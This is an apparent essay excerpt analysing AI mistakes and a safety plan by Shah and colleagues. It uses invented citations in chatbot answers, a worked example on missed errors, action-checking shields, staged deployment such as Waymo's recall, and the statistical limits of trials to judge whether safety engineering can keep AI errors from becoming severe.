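Citations can make an unchecked answer look checked. Asked about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations with links to BBC articles. The EBU's reviewers found that two seemed invented and that Perplexity had changed the wording of the third. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. Readers can catch such errors by opening the links, but those who only notice the links may trust the answer more than if it had none.

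Some checks are easy enough that people could keep doing them even as AI improves. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. This fits the experiments in which models judged their work more accurately when they reviewed it, though asking again won't help when all the available sources are wrong.

### Missed errors and the amount of use

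The number of errors people miss depends on the system, its users and how much they use it. In this invented example, the new system makes a fifth as many errors per output as the old one, but people catch a smaller share of them.

| | Old system | New system, same use | New system, ten times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% | 40% |
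| Errors missed | 10 | 6 | 60 |

With the same amount of use, total errors fall from 50 to 10, but the share that people miss rises from 20% to 60%, so missed errors fall only from 10 to 6. If people still caught 80% of errors, they would miss only 2, so the lower catch rate removes half of the possible improvement. Missed errors return to 10 if use grows by two thirds, and reach 60 if it grows tenfold. To keep them at 10 with ten times the use, people would have to catch 90% of errors, which is more than they caught when errors were common.

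The new system does not necessarily do six times as much harm, because it also produces 9,900 correct outputs instead of 950, and people might otherwise have done the extra 9,000 tasks by hand. If they had made an error they missed in 2% of those tasks, they would have added 180 missed errors, compared with 54 from the system. In that case, there would be more AI errors but fewer errors overall. If nobody would have done the extra tasks without AI, the comparison looks worse because all 54 errors are new.

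In the example, all errors are also equally harmful. If people now trust the system with more important work, and the missed errors therefore do twice as much damage on average, the harm rises from 10 units to 12 even with the same amount of use.

### Can safety engineering keep mistakes from becoming severe?

Shah and colleagues could accept all of this and still leave mistakes out of their plan, because they address only severe harm, and invented citations and wrong death tolls are far less serious. A mistake in their sense is a short sequence of outputs, so damage that builds up slowly from millions of small errors would more naturally count as a structural risk, which they also leave out.

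Shah and colleagues argue that there are few situations in which a handful of actions could cause severe harm without an adversary involved, so developers and governments can simply keep AI out of them. One example is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed humans should control. This seems the most dependable of their measures, since it doesn't require anyone to predict how a system will fail. But a ban on AI decisions may still allow AI advice. If the official who receives it behaves like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, human control could become a formality without anyone breaking the rule.

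Another measure is a *shield*, a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out. One shield helped to keep a data centre within safe operating limits while an AI system controlled its cooling. Shields work well where engineers can write down what "safe" means. They also apply the same test every time, whereas a person who sees one dangerous action in 10,000 may stop looking.

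A shield can still fail for the same reason as the system it protects. Suppose a power grid agent proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 times and the shield misses 1% of these. If the failures are independent, one action in a million does damage. But if half of the agent's dangerous actions result from an out-of-date maintenance record that the shield also relies on, the shield misses all of those, and the rate rises to about one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. The remedy is to give the shield its own source of information, such as a temperature sensor on the line, since a more capable agent would not help much.

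Shah and colleagues also recommend staged deployment, in which developers test a system in steadily riskier settings and fix problems as they appear. They cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Yet in December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. That error would barely affect crash rates, since a car that illegally passes a bus usually hits nobody. Staged deployment exposed the problem before it led to a disaster, but only after the cars were already driving among schoolchildren.

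If a system completes n independent uses in a trial without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures in the next million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure, in conditions like those in which the system will later be used. That is feasible for taxis but much harder for a system that people will rely on only in emergencies.

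Staged deployment also takes time, but Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to notice and react to new problems. Their plan assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to the effort that goes into them, but explicitly doesn't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. That may be enough for laboratory tests, which developers can run more quickly with more computers. But some mistakes in a hospital or a power grid appear only in winter, so developers may have to wait months to find them, however many computers they have.

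The argument from past success has a similar weakness. Safety engineering has an excellent record partly because engineers learned from accidents. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that, with severe risks, nobody can wait to observe the harm before deciding how to prevent it. Near misses can replace some of that experience if someone recognises and reports them. Shah and colleagues cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which managers did not take lower-level concerns seriously enough, as a warning about AI systems that split a problem into nested parts and lose important context on the way. Engineers knew about the danger to Challenger, but their knowledge did not change the decision to launch.

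### Discoveries and weapons

These measures are weakest in the two settings that Shah and colleagues single out. One is research that accidentally produces a dangerous technology. They imagine an AI that designs a new compound that is unexpectedly destructive, like ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Overseers who knew everything the AI knew would still approve the design, because the AI did not foresee how the compound would behave in the world.

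Keeping AI out of dangerous research projects requires knowing which projects are dangerous. A safety shield has no list of safe limits for a substance that has never existed, and a staged trial fails if the first batch can spread. Ordinary laboratory precautions, such as containment and outside review before anyone makes the substance, would still help. A more capable system can invent more dangerous things, but it may also be better at foreseeing the danger. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether developers put as much effort into training systems to look for hazards as into training them to make discoveries.

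The other setting is war, where competition makes it hardest to keep AI out of extreme-stakes decisions. The exception also exposes a gap in their claim that defences against adversaries should be enough against accidents. Armed forces have more defences against adversaries than anyone else, but those defences are designed to stop an enemy's attack. If a warning system mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile, the danger comes from its own side's response.
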